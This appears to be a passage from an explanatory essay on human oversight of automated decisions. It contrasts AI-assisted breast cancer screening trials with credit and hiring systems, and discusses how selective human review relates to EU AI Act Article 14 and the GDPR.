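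Health services are already acting on these results. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have begun to introduce the method. In November 2026, England launched a £10 million trial that is expected to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The trial will compare the cost of two readers with the cost of using AI as the second reader or for triage (ISRCTN registry entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*).

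### Why hiring and credit are harder

The Swedish researchers could count both false alarms and missed cancers, because biopsies show which suspected cancers are real and a cancer registry records most missed tumours within two years. A bank has to wait years to see who defaults, and neither banks nor employers learn how the people they turned down would have done. Without those outcomes, they can't calculate *p* for refusals with any confidence, and if they set the threshold by guessing, officers may review the wrong files.

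The bank could find out by lending to some refused applicants at random. If a fifth of 100 such borrowers defaulted, it would lose €100,000, and it would have knowingly lent to people its own system had predicted would default. An employer could run a similar test more easily by interviewing a few candidates the software had rejected, which would take some hours and hurt nobody.

The reviewers differ too. Eleven of the 16 Swedish radiologists read more than 5,000 scans a year, and their task was to judge whether the scan in front of them showed a tumour. The bail judges and hiring managers who overruled a score were mostly predicting the future, and they mostly did worse than the score. When *f* is high and *h* is low, hardly any case is doubtful enough to be worth sending to a person.

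Medical screening is also unusual in having so many easy cases. Where 99% of people are healthy, software can set aside half of them with very little risk. Two hundred applicants for an office job don't include nearly as many easy cases, and people may disagree about who the best candidate was even after the person hired has worked there for a year. Applicants, unlike tumours, also adapt to the software. Once they learn that gaps in a CV lower their ranking, they will hide the gaps.

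Even the Swedish trial can't show whether the triage worked equally well across racial and ethnic groups, because it did not record race or ethnicity. That question would matter a great deal to an employer.

Some parts of a loan decision do resemble a mammogram. An officer can check in a minute whether the scorer read a payslip correctly, or whether a missed payment was the bank's own booking error. For errors like these, the bank can measure *p*, *h* and *f* and choose cases much as the radiologists did. For the forecast itself, the bank would do better to rely on aggregate monitoring and on appeals from people who object.

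### Whether selective review meets Article 14

Selective review probably satisfies Article 14 for most high-risk systems, provided that the lender's officers can still stop the system and can open and change the 4,600 decisions that were not referred to them. The draft European standard supports this reading, since it includes alert-triggered intervention, which resembles a referral, and retrospective review, which resembles a random audit.

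Letting a system select which of its own decisions a person will see is uncomfortable. A random audit reduces the problem because the system has no influence on which cases are drawn. Letting people set the threshold for review also helps. The provider can recommend a threshold, but it doesn't know how good the bank's officers are, and the break-even point depends more on their skill than on anything in the software's manual.

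Even if the lender meets Article 14 and chooses the 400 cases for human review well, it still needs an exception under the GDPR for the 4,600 solely automated decisions. If the provider's instructions require an officer to confirm every refusal, the lender must follow them too.

Leaving scans unread would be harder to justify than leaving loan applications unread, because a patient can die if a scan is wrongly tagged normal, and there is usually time for someone to look. A screening programme could argue that it has reduced the risk if it finds more cancers with fewer false alarms than two radiologists do. The German calculation supports that argument, but a regulator would be right to ask for a trial in which nobody reads the scans tagged normal before accepting it.

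A regulator might ask the lender why its credit scorer gives 4,600 applicants a day an answer that no person has looked at. The lender could reply with its measured catch rate, its break-even point and the results of its last audit. Its reply would be much weaker if it had chosen to review 400 files simply because it employs seven officers.
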